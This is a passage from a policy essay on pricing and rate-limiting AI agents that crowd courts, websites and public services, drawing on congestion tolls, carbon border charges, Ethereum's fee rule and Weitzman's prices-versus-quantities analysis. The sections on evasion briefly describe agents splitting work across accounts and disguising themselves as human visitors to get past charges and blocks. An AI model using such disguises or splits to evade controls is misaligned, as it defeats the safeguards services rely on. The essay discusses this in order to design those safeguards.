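| Norway | The data center's electricity | Can influence the use of power, but does not suffer the delay |
| Germany | Each claim the court receives | Suffers the delay and can see the queue |

Brazil, the United States and Norway have little reason to adjust their taxes to the length of a German court's queue, or to send the revenue to Germany. If all three imposed a tax, the user might pay part of each, and the court would still have no money for more clerks.

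Germany is also the hardest of the four to avoid, because the German claims can't go to a court in Portugal, just as a driver who needs to reach midtown Manhattan can't use the streets of Boston. By contrast, Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centers may lead companies to move their computing to another country.

The court can also require payment before it accepts a claim, so it doesn't need a foreign government's help to collect. Road tolls that rely on cameras lack this advantage, because a camera can photograph a car but can't stop it. The American embassy in London has long refused to pay the city's congestion charge, arguing that it is a tax from which diplomats are exempt, and by the end of 2023 its unpaid bills and fines exceeded £14 million.

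Private services need even less from governments, because a website's owner can set a price for access without a new tax law. Jurisdiction becomes a larger problem when the harm has no location, or when the country that suffers it wants to influence what companies do abroad. Governments have tried to do this with carbon border charges and digital services taxes.

#### Carbon border charges

The European Union makes many of its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. If foreign factories paid nothing, steelmaking might move abroad and the emissions would continue there, a problem called leakage. The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) therefore applies the EU's carbon price to imports of iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity.

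The EU cannot easily charge a steelworks in India for its emissions, so it charges the European importer. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, reports that importers can start buying certificates on February 1, 2027, to cover the emissions from making goods they imported in 2026. In December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the system, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

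Other countries have objected strongly to the EU's carbon border charge. India and South Africa resent the EU's decision to impose its own carbon price on them, and many see the charge as a limit on poorer countries' industrial development (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026). The United States calls it a discriminatory trade rule and is investigating it (Euronews, *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*, 2026). Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, which set up a panel on September 25 (Garg, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*).

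The border charge shows that a government can charge for harm that begins abroad if something identifiable enters its territory and someone there is responsible for it. A shipment of steel meets both conditions. An AI service, however, arrives over the internet without passing through customs. If a company in Lyon sells a report that an agent wrote in Texas, no inspector can tell from the report how many tokens the agent used.

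A fee at the German court also avoids much of the political trouble. Germans and Brazilians would pay the same amount for using a German service. The EU's trading partners object to a European price on what happens inside their own factories, which this fee would not impose.

#### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax applies to a large technology company's revenue from users in a country, even if the company has no office there. *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that more than a dozen countries have introduced such taxes. The EU is considering a 3% tax to help pay for its budget from 2028 to 2034, according to *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026), which Peters wrote for an industry association that opposes the tax.

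Digital services taxes usually apply only to the largest companies, most of which are American. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The threat came a day after the EU ratified such a deal (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In November the State Department repeated that it rejects any EU-wide tax, which Ireland also opposes (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*).

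The threatened tariff can easily cost more than the tax would raise. Suppose large digital companies take in €2 billion a year from a country's residents, so a 3% tax would raise €60 million. If the country also sells €10 billion worth of goods to the United States each year, a 100% tariff could cost its exporters far more than €60 million, even if they kept most of their sales.

A European tax on AI companies' revenue from agents would probably meet the same reaction, because the leading companies in that market are American too. It would also do little to reduce crowding in a court, since a company would owe the same tax on an agent whether it flooded the court or never contacted it.

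## Who would count the actions, and how could the charge be avoided?

A fee that a court collects at its own portal avoids most of these disputes between governments. But someone could also count an agent's actions elsewhere, and for some harms the portal is the wrong place to count them.

Suppose a law firm wants an early hearing. Its agent runs on a rented cloud server and uses an AI company's model. The model writes a short program that checks the court's online calendar 5,000 times in an hour until a date opens up. The agent then files two documents and pays a $20 fee for each. Five parties have records of this work.

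| Who could count | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The tokens, and an instruction to run a program | The 5,000 requests |
| Cloud host | The server's running time and the data it sent | What the requests asked for, and whether an AI agent sent them |
| Law firm, as the agent's operator | Everything the agent did | Other people's requests to the court |
| Payment company | Two payments of $20 | The 5,000 free requests |
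| Court | The 5,000 requests, the two filings and everyone else's use of the portal | The tokens, anything the agent did elsewhere, and perhaps that it was an agent |

The AI company can read every instruction its model writes to a tool, and it already bills for tools that run on its own computers. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists web searches at $10 per 1,000, plus token charges. But when a program runs on the customer's server, the company sees only one instruction and one result, whether the program sends five requests or 5,000.

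The cloud host could measure the traffic leaving the server. But encryption hides whether a request read a calendar or filed a lawsuit, and a hand-written program would produce the same traffic as an AI agent.

The law firm has the fullest record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops website login standards, advises companies to log everything their agents do, for security reasons. But the firm would also owe the charge, so a tax authority would need someone else's records to check the firm's count.

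Only the court sees its whole load, so it is the natural place to collect a load charge. An own-rate charge for runaway agents needs a count of everything one agent does, which only the operator has. Companies that handle traffic for many websites come closest to being able to check that count independently. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. If a fifth of the 10,000 shops in the price-comparison example used Cloudflare, the company could see the agent send 2,000 requests a minute, while each shop would see only one.

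### Speed is already for sale

AI companies already charge more for speed. In September 2026, a million tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $25 for customers who could wait, $50 at normal speed and $100 in fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a similar option that produces text up to 2.5 times faster from the same model and costs $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5.

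These premiums pay for chips. Fast mode gives each request more computing power, according to Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*. When Anthropic introduced it in February 2026, it cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). Fast mode for the newest Opus model costs almost three-quarters less, but nothing suggests that the harm fast agents do to courts or websites has fallen by as much.

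Fast mode sells a shorter wait, as express delivery does, so it isn't an own-rate charge either. Ten agents at normal speed can together act four times as fast as one agent in fast mode, and their owner pays no premium. Sending many simple requests also doesn't require an expensive model. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $2.40 per million output tokens in fast mode, less than a tenth of Astra's price at its slowest speed.

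In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced pricing closer to a congestion toll. Fortune (2026) reports a price of $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*. The Next Web (2026) explains that the company runs short of chips when everyone uses its models at once. The price therefore reflects a burden on others, but only on DeepSeek's other customers.

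DeepSeek's peak pricing can encourage agents to act when people outside the company are busiest. Its peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026). In summer, that is 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 to 6 a.m. in New York. A New York firm's agents therefore get the cheaper rate throughout the working day, when the local courts are busiest. Anthropic's busy hours are different. For two weeks in March 2026, it doubled customers' usage allowances except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. New York time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

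APIYI, which resells access to DeepSeek's models, charges the peak rate around the clock, so its customers save nothing by waiting for off-peak hours. If a government collected a load charge from AI companies, users might likewise pay a flat fee.

### Billing crawlers

Websites have a standard reply for unpaid requests, code 402 ("payment required"), but they hardly used it until Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A site's owner can let a given crawler in for free, block it or charge it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The crawler's request includes the price its operator will pay, either an exact amount or a maximum. Cloudflare adds up the successful requests, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

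The owner sets one price per request for the whole site, so this is a volume charge. It could become a load charge, without adding much to the system, if the site raised its price at busy times. Crawlers with the lowest maximum prices would then have to come back later.

Refusals are common, but little is known about payments. By August 2025, Cloudflare customers were sending over a billion 402 replies on an average day. Many may not have named a price, since a site can use the reply just to give an email address for licensing inquiries (Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*). Nobody has published how much sites earn from these replies (Something Inc.'s marketing blog).

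The evidence that "payment required" replies reduce traffic is an anecdote from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Beyond block or allow* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that some bots kept sending requests despite being blocked, but stopped when the site switched its reply from "forbidden" to "payment required". This reduced the load without anyone paying, but it doesn't show whether a price would lead crawlers to space out their requests.

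In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving toward "pay per use", in which a site earns money when an AI answer uses its content. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. That is a good reason to pay writers by use, but charging by use is a worse way to reduce load. A company whose crawler fetched a page a hundred times would owe nothing if it never used the page. Conroy also reports that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed. Even a tiny price per request would discourage this, but Cloudflare instead plans to tell AI companies which pages have changed.

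#### Payments without an account

A newer system called x402 lets software pay without registering first. The website replies with a price, and the buyer repeats the request with a signed payment, nearly always in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. *Who's Actually Paying* (Hodge, 2026) counted 198.9 million such payments, worth $52.7 million, in the 16 months from May 2025. Cloudflare's customers send about five times that many 402 replies in a day.

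Few of the payments seem to come from AI agents. Hodge first excluded about half of the money because buyers were paying themselves or the payments looked suspicious in other ways. Of the remaining $25.6 million, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like spending by agents. The range is wide because an agent and a scheduled script leave the same record. The tests may also miss agents that repeatedly buy one thing at the same price.

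A tax that applied only to AI agents would need to distinguish them from scripts for every payment, but a load charge wouldn't, since a script crowds a website as much as an agent does.

### Hasan's fee per delegated visit

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, proposes a fee for a different harm. When people send agents to read websites for them, advertisers lose the chance to reach those people, and the sites lose advertising income. In Hasan's model, a person's view of an ad is worth *v* to an advertiser and an agent's view is worth nothing. Advertisers know what share of visits, *a*, come from agents but can't tell which ones, so they pay *v*(1 − *a*) for every view.

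When a user delegates a visit, the advertising market loses *v* and the AI company earns a profit of *m*. The user ignores both effects, so the correct fee per delegated visit is *v* − *m*. If a person's view is worth 2 cents and the AI company earns half a cent, the fee is 1.5 cents. A user who gains 1 cent from delegating would then visit the site in person, while one who gains 3 cents would still send the agent.

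The fee is the same at any speed and any hour, so it is a volume charge. It also depends on strong assumptions, including that each delegated visit replaces exactly one visit by a person. A real agent may open 20 pages where a person would have opened one. The advertisers still lose only one person's view, so the fee for this harm should apply once, not 20 times. The other 19 visits may burden the server, which is a separate harm that the model leaves out.

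Hasan also concludes that a site always earns more by charging agents than by blocking or ignoring them. This assumes that no agents leave when charged, since each site's content is hard to replace. The assumption may hold for a scientific journal, but some bots left Stack Overflow when it asked for payment.

Charging the fee also requires knowing which visits are delegated. The advertisers in the model don't know this, but the AI company often does, at least when its own product visits the site. Hasan suggests that a government could collect the fee, or that publishers could jointly demand it from AI companies, which would pass it on to their users.

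### Loops hidden inside one call

A charge also gives people a reason to rearrange their work to owe less, as Indian traders did when they moved orders from derivatives to shares. In 2023, Slesinsky proposed taxing calls to language models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that such a tax would favor the wrong technology, because people would make fewer, larger calls and use the most powerful models available so that each call was worth the tax. AI companies might also build the loop into a single call.

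Suppose a small model can do a job in 50 calls at 0.1 cents each, or 5 cents total, while a large model can do it in one call for 40 cents. A tax of 1 cent per call makes the large model cheaper, at 41 cents against 55 cents for the small one. If the AI company packs the small model's 50 steps into one call, the tax falls from 50 cents to 1 cent for the same work.

Mowshowitz was right about the loops. Models now often reason for many steps within one call, and can search the web several times before replying. A tax on calls would leave most of these steps and searches untaxed.

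A charge on outside actions largely avoids the problem. If the job requires three requests to a court and the court charges 1 cent for each, the owner pays 3 cents with either model. The small model then costs 8 cents in total and the large one 43 cents, so the charge doesn't affect the choice between them. The charge also doesn't depend on how many calls the owner needed to produce the requests.

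But people can also pack more into each action. If a court charges per filing, an agent can combine ten claims into one 400-page document, which may take the clerks just as long to read as ten separate filings. The charge would have to rise with the page count or the staff time needed. Packing more into an action is sometimes useful, though. The law firm's agent could ask once for the whole calendar, or ask the court to notify it of a free date, instead of checking 5,000 times.

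Mowshowitz also asked who would make an out-of-control AI system pay its taxes, since tax authorities work far too slowly to stop it. If a court portal requires payment up front, no one has to find the system or its owner to collect the fee, but this wouldn't stop a system that breaks into the portal. Mowshowitz was mainly worried about the dangers of very capable models and preferred a tax on training them, which a court fee can't replace.

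### Splitting the work among accounts

In the earlier hypothetical example, each request beyond 600 in an hour costs 0.2 cents, so an agent that sends 3,600 requests in an hour owes $6. If its owner splits the requests equally among six accounts, each account sends 600 and the owner pays nothing. If the hour were crowded, a load charge of 1 cent per request would come to $36 whether the owner used one account or six.

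Each extra account saves the owner up to $1.20 an hour, or $28.80 a day if the agent never stops, so the owner could recover a sign-up fee of a few dollars within a few hours. In some systems, new accounts are free. South warns that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has allowed any program to register itself and receive credentials, which creates large numbers of anonymous users.

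Splitting the payment reminders among agents that fail independently made a runaway fault less harmful, so a tax authority couldn't treat every division of work as evasion. To identify evasion, the authority would need to know who owns the accounts and whether the agents share a model and instructions.

Load charges can have a similar weakness. If a court gives everyone ten free requests a day so that ordinary people don't have to pay, an agent with a thousand accounts gets 10,000 free requests a day.

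### Private models

Representative Casar's bill would tax some businesses that run open-weight models themselves, but the government would have to find them, because no AI company counts their tokens. If AI companies collected a charge based on how fast each customer's own agents act, it would push the customers it most needs to reach toward running models privately. Customers who run agents constantly would owe the most, and they can also spread the cost of their own computers over the most work.

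Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026) argued in May that DeepSeek had to keep its prices near cost because developers could run its models themselves. Three months later, DeepSeek raised its prices more than fourfold. It evidently expected many customers to pay more rather than buy or rent hardware. A tax of a few percent would therefore probably not drive most customers away, but a charge large enough to change how fast agents act might.

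A charge collected at the receiving service avoids this problem because a request from a private model reaches the same court portal and joins the same queue as any other.

### Passing as a person

If a website charges agents but not people, an agent can avoid the charge by pretending to be a person. Many agents already look like people. Stack Overflow reports that crawlers use real browser software to imitate human visitors so well that advertisers pay for ads only the crawlers see. Some agents click through websites on their users' behalf, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the users' own.

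Blocking agents creates the same incentive to disguise them. Since September 15, 2026, new websites on Cloudflare have by default blocked AI agents from pages with advertising, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Pushes AI Companies To Pay For Publishers' Content* (2026). An agent that identifies itself can't read those pages, while a disguised one may get through.

A court could charge people and agents the same price at crowded times, so that agents would gain nothing by posing as people. This would be fair to everyone else in the queue, but it would charge people who previously used the court for free, and any free allowance for them would bring back the problem of multiple accounts.

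### Identity and privacy

Engineers are developing ways for honest agents to identify themselves. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent cryptographically signs each web request to prove which company's platform sent it. South describes it as a passport for agents, and companies including Cloudflare and Vercel support it.

The signature identifies the platform but not the owner. That is enough for a load charge, since the court can bill the platform, which can bill its customer. An own-rate charge requires knowing who owns each agent. South discusses credentials that name both the agent and the person it acts for, which could identify the owner, but only if every service asked for them. Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, perhaps at another company, so the credentials would have to record the whole chain. Otherwise, the owner could avoid the charge by splitting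 the work among agents, without opening any new accounts.

Adding up one person's actions across many services would also expose what those actions were. A record of an agent contacting a debt adviser, a clinic and a family court on the same day would reveal a lot about its owner. South warns that the traceability needed for audits makes such profiles possible. The report suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has permission to see a file, without revealing who it is. In principle, an agent could use the same methods to prove that it had stayed below a speed threshold, but South considers fitting them into existing identity systems and regulations a significant challenge.

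A load charge needs much less information, because the court only has to know that someone has paid. It could sell prepaid credits that don't identify the buyer, as a driver can pay cash at a tollbooth. But paying without registering is not always private. The x402 payments that Hodge counted are recorded on public ledgers, where anyone can follow a buyer's address from one seller to the next.

If enough websites require identification, South expects a two-tier web, with known agents allowed in and anonymous ones restricted. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who sends an agent to find out how to report their employer. They would have to identify themselves or do without the agent, even to send a single request when traffic is low.

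## How would the price be set, and would a rate limit do better?

A court that wanted to charge agents for the delay they cause would have no figure to start from, because nobody appears to have measured the marginal external cost of an agent's action at any service. The court could estimate from its own records how much one more request delays the others. Pricing a day's delay would be harder, because one person may be waiting for a copy of an old judgment and another for a hearing that could stop an eviction.

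One solution is to set a target load and adjust the price until the load matches it. Singapore adjusts its road tolls this way every few months, and software can adjust prices every few seconds.

### A price that follows a target

Ethereum is a public ledger, used mostly for digital money, that thousands of computers maintain together. About every 12 seconds the network adds a block of transactions, and each block has limited room. Since 2021, every transaction has had to pay a base fee for each unit of computing work it needs. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP 1559*, proposed the rule that resets this fee after each block:

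next fee = current fee × [1 + ⅛ × (use − target) / target]

A block can hold at most twice the target. A full block therefore raises the fee by one-eighth, an empty one lowers it by one-eighth, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged. Six full blocks in a row double the fee (1.125⁶ is about 2.03), which takes little more than a minute. About 20 full blocks in a row raise it tenfold.

Senders state the most they will pay. An agent's owner could likewise tell it to file a document once the price falls below 20 cents. Because the fee moves in small steps, agents would not all have a reason to act at the same moment, as they would at the end of a peak period.

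The fee can still overshoot. Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes a burst of urgent transactions that fills several blocks and drives up the fee. If nobody else will pay more than the old price, the next blocks stay empty until the fee comes down. After a burst from agents, a court portal with this rule might sit idle while ordinary users wait for the price to fall.

The more serious limitation is that the rule keeps the load near the target whether or not the target is right. In the earlier example of an office that can handle 100 requests a day, each request was worth $2.50 to its sender and a day's wait cost $10. An adjusting fee would settle at the following levels.

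| Target, in requests per day | Fee | Cost of the delay that one more request imposes on others | Value created per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.30 | $0.20 | $115.00 |
| 80 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $160.00 |
| 95 | $0.50 | $38.00 | $47.50 |

With a target of 95, the office would charge 50 cents for a request that costs others $38, though its steady load might make it seem well run. The office can check for this mistake by comparing the fee with its estimate of the harm, then lowering the target if the harm is greater or raising it if the fee is greater. This requires estimating what a day's wait costs, but a rough estimate would be enough to notice a 76-fold difference.

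### When a limit does better

If an office knew exactly how people would respond to a price, it could get the same load by charging $2 and receiving 80 requests or by limiting itself to 80 requests. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the office has to guess their response.

Suppose the office expects the best load to be 80 requests an hour, at a price of $2, and each additional request is worth 5 cents less than the one before. If each request then turns out to be worth $1 more than the office thought, a limit still holds the number at 80, while a fixed price of $2 lets in 20 more, worth a total of $50 to their senders.

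The harm from the 20 extra requests depends on how steeply harm rises with each request. If each request makes the next one 1 cent more harmful, the extra requests do $42 of harm, and the price is $8 better than the limit. If each makes the next one 20 cents more harmful, they do $80 of harm, and the limit is $30 better than the price.

Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

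Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2*C*″²

Weitzman had in mind a good such as clean air. Here the good is restraint, meaning the requests that people don't send. *C*″ is how quickly the value of the next request falls as people send more, which is 5 cents in the example. *B*″ is negative, and its size is how quickly the harm from the next request rises. σ² is the variance of the office's error about what requests are worth to their senders, which is 1 if the office is always $1 too high or too low. The price does better when Δ is positive, which happens when the value falls faster than the harm rises, and the limit does better when Δ is negative.

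The office's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it makes a price and a limit worse by the same amount. Not having an estimate of agents' external costs is therefore no reason in itself to prefer a limit. However, a limit does somewhat better relative to a price when requests tend to be most valuable at the times they do the most harm, as on the last day for filing appeals.

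#### Far from capacity and close to it

In a queue, the harm from one more request rises much faster when the office is busy. If a day's wait costs $10, each additional daily request raises the harm from the next by about 1 cent when the office gets 50 a day, by about 22 cents at 80, and by $15.60 at 95. If each additional request is also worth 5 cents less than the one before, a price does better below roughly 70 requests a day, because a strict limit at a quiet office turns away useful requests that would have delayed hardly anyone. Above that, a limit does better, because a price that is slightly too low can produce a very long queue when the office is close to capacity.

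A price that rises with load, set to the harm one more request would do, works better than either a fixed price or a fixed rate limit, because senders would then stop at the right point whatever their requests turned out to be worth. Weitzman set aside such schedules as too complicated to use. That objection is weaker for agents, which can check the price before each request, but someone still has to estimate how the harm changes with load.

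Weitzman also showed that a price gains an advantage when many senders' needs vary independently. A price leads the senders with the least valuable requests to hold back, whereas a separate quota for each sender cuts everyone's requests. This advantage disappears if all the senders' needs rise together, as they might when thousands of agents react to the same news.

A rate limit is often easier to run than a price, since the office only has to check whether someone has exceeded it, not bill anyone. Companies also seem to find direct orders convenient. Weitzman pointed out that private firms almost never allocate their own resources by setting internal prices and letting each division maximize its profit.

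The choice between a price and a limit can also differ by country. Weitzman (2019) argues in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* that when pollution crosses borders, each government should still compare its own two slopes, provided the uncertainties in different places are independent. By the same logic, a German court near capacity could limit claims while a less busy court in another country charged for them.

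#### Rare but very large harms

The formula assumes smooth curves, but some harms rise suddenly past a threshold. Suppose a medical alert line can take 100 automated reports an hour. Above that, it has a one-in-1,000 chance each hour of missing an emergency, which would do $10 million of harm. The 101st report adds $10,000 of expected harm, while the hundredth added almost none. A firm limit of 100 would prevent that harm, whereas a price that keeps the average at 90 would let the line go over 100 whenever reports were worth more than expected.

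Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would get them from the cheapest suppliers, but too few planes would mean disaster, so ordering a fixed number is safer. He thought a badly chosen price could be disastrous more often than a badly chosen quantity could, so cautious planners would often prefer limits.

The alert line could use both a price and a rate limit, as Ethereum does. Ethereum's base fee handles ordinary changes in demand, and its maximum block size holds no matter how much people will pay. When a single action can do all the harm, such as publishing a patient's record, the only safeguards that help are banning the action or requiring a person to approve it first.

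### Limits per person do not limit the total

AI has recently made scientific papers much easier to produce. Expert reviewers' time is the bottleneck for conferences, which have responded with several kinds of limits.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions, and its organizers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 in total. STOC's public list had 1,665 papers in early November. Some may have been withdrawn since, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors did not upload a video explaining it by November 16.

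The total might have been higher without the cap. But a thousand new authors can add a thousand papers without any of them nearing the limit. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set its limit at 20 papers per author to stop extreme cases. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. The organizers also allow each author only one paper with no author qualified to review. They worry that experienced researchers will now sell or give away their names as co-authors, which would get around the rule much as splitting work among accounts gets around a rate limit.

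ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the total instead. The service organizes peer review for conferences on language technology. Between January and May 2026, its submissions rose by 62% to 17,087 while the number of reviewers rose by 23% to 10,636, according to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*. Since October, each paper has needed a named, qualified person who will review other papers, and one person can support at most two papers. The remaining papers enter a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity is left.

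#### Limits for claimants

A benefits agency could allow each person one open claim per benefit. This would work better than a website's limit per account, because the agency already has to know who each claimant is. The rule would stop an agent from sending the same claim 50 times, but it would not limit 50,000 people who each send one claim with a chatbot's help, which is closer to what the flooding study found. It shouldn't block those people if they are entitled to the money, although the agency would then have to decide whose claim to handle first.

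A limit can also depend on the quality of earlier submissions. JPART, a public administration journal, normally lets an author submit three manuscripts a year, but only two if the editors reject both without sending them to reviewers. An open-source project could use the same rule for bug reports. A careful reporter could then send more than someone whose agent keeps inventing flaws, and the maintainers would not need to know whether either used AI.

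### Tradable allowances for computation

A limit on total use can still let people pay for more, if they can buy someone else's share. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes this for the power that AI companies use to run their models, but not to train them. A government would give companies free allowances each year, and efficient companies could sell their surplus or save it for later.

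The number of allowances would be

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

where *O* is the amount of computation the company does, *B* is a benchmark for power per operation, and *C* is an adjustment that a regulator can make for particular companies. A company that doubles its computation would therefore eventually get twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi want this so that growing companies don't move abroad, but it means that the scheme has no firm cap. It rewards companies for using less power per operation, not for running their models less.

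They also prove that companies would do less computation under the scheme. But the proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, while under the formula they grow with its computation. If *C* is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark would eventually receive enough free allowances to cover any growth, so the scheme would give it little reason to limit its computation.

Yearly allowances for computation would not help a crowded court either, for the same reason that a token tax would not. The court could instead issue 5,000 request slots for each minute and let agents trade them. The total would be fixed, and the slots would go to the agents whose owners valued them most. Unlike carbon permits, the slots would have to expire. Otherwise, agents could save unused slots from the night and use them all at 10 the next morning.

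### Free at first, then charged

Some schemes charge only people who submit more than a certain number of items. IJCAI-ECAI, a joint AI conference, charges $100 per paper under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission. Someone who submits one solo paper therefore pays nothing. If they submit a second, both papers lose the waiver, so the second adds $200 to the bill and a third adds $100.

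This protects newcomers, but it has the same weakness as a cap per person. ACL Rolling Review considered giving new authors one free submission and decided against it. In the cycle that overwhelmed its reviewers, 38% of papers came without anyone to review other papers in return, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper.

A free allowance also removes the reason to avoid busy hours, since someone with ten free requests a day can send them all at the busiest time. A court could instead give every resident $20 of credit a year and pay out whatever is left. A person who files one document at a busy hour for $5 would keep $15, and a person who waits until a free period would keep $20. Neither would be worse off than without the charge, and both would have a reason to wait. The court would have to verify who is a resident, and heavy users would have to pay enough to cover the credits.

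### People who cannot pay

Fees are among the fastest ways for a government to reduce a flood of requests, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures often make access less equal. If the family that was owed $900 in the earlier example has only $40 in the bank, it can't pay a $60 fee, even though its claim is worth far more than the delay the claim would cause.

Weitzman used a simple model in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977) to show that a price is better than rationing at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal. If needs are similar and incomes are unequal, a priced good goes mostly to richer people. Companies that send agents to collect prices from a website probably fit the first case, since most can afford a small fee and some need the data much more than others. Applicants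 for disability benefits are closer to the second case.

Refunding the fee to people whose claims succeed would discourage hopeless claims, but the family with $40 would still need $60 at the start. It would also make the fee less effective at spreading claims out over time, because a good claim filed at a busy time delays others as much as a bad one. Fee waivers avoid both the upfront cost and the sharp cutoff of a means test only if they are easy to get, and someone has to review the applications.

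#### Rationing by need or by lottery

In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, the British civic technology group mySociety argues that once AI removes the tedium that used to limit demand, services should openly choose new criteria for access so that they don't end up favoring people with more resources. It mentions Britain's information regulator, which prioritizes complaints with wider public benefit, and the British Academy, which chooses partly at random among grant applications above a set score.

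Rationing by need puts an eviction hearing ahead of a request for an old judgment, which a flat fee or a lottery might not do. But staff must judge how urgent each case is, which uses staff time that is already scarce, and a chatbot can make any case sound urgent. A lottery takes almost no staff time and doesn't favor the wealthy, as long as each person gets only one entry. Otherwise, an agent can improve its owner's chances by entering a thousand times. A lottery can decide which papers a conference reviews, but it could only decide the order in which people receive benefits they have a legal right to.

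A service can sometimes avoid rationing by publishing answers that many people can use. MySociety runs a website that publishes requests for government information and the replies, so the next person who wants the same document can read it there instead of sending the agency another request.

### Could the charge pay for more capacity?

People might accept a charge more readily if it paid for shorter queues. Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz showed in 1962 that, under certain conditions, the best toll on a road raises exactly enough to pay for the best size of road.

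Suppose *V* drivers use a road with capacity *K*, and each driver's travel cost *c* depends only on the ratio *V*/*K*. Let *c*′ be the rate at which that cost rises with the ratio. One more driver adds *c*′/*K* to the cost of each of the *V* drivers, so the correct toll is *c*′*V*/*K* and the revenue is *c*′*V*²/*K*. One more unit of capacity saves drivers *c*′*V*²/*K*² in total and is worth building as long as that saving exceeds its price, *k*. At the best size, *c*′*V*²/*K*² = *k*, and multiplying both sides by *K* shows that the revenue equals the total cost of the road, *kK*.

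The result holds only if capacity costs the same per unit at any size and planners can add it in small amounts. If a correctly priced road brings in more than its capacity costs, the road is too small.

An office with a single queue does not quite meet the conditions, because delay there depends on more than the ratio of requests to capacity. If both double, the average time to an answer falls by half. Suppose 90 requests a day arrive at an office that can handle 100, and a day's wait costs $10. The correct fee is $9 per request. The office is the right size if the capacity to handle one more request a day also costs $9 a day. Its capacity then costs $900 a day, and the fees bring in $810. In this kind of queue, correct fees cover the time when staff are busy, but the idle time that keeps waits short must be paid for by someone else. If the office waives the fee for 60% of its users and the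 load stays the same, it collects only $324.

Letting the office keep the money also gives it a reason to prefer long queues, since a more crowded office can charge more. Ethereum avoids this by destroying the base fee, so the operators who assemble the blocks gain nothing by pushing it up. But the destroyed money can't fund new capacity. A court could keep the revenue if a separate body set the target.

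Fee revenue also has to be able to buy more of what is scarce. IJCAI-ECAI spends its fees on its reviewers and gives conference registration discounts to those who do the most useful work. If a paper needs three reviews of four hours each, a $100 fee comes to about $8 an hour, and papers with a waiver contribute nothing. That may persuade existing reviewers to take more care, but it will not train new ones. An agency can use fee revenue to hire caseworkers, but volunteer maintainers may not want a paid job.

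ACL Rolling Review avoids this difficulty by requiring reviews instead of a fee, so a paper that adds to the reviewers' work also brings a reviewer. Litigants cannot supply a federal court with judges, but their fees could pay for more clerks and better software.
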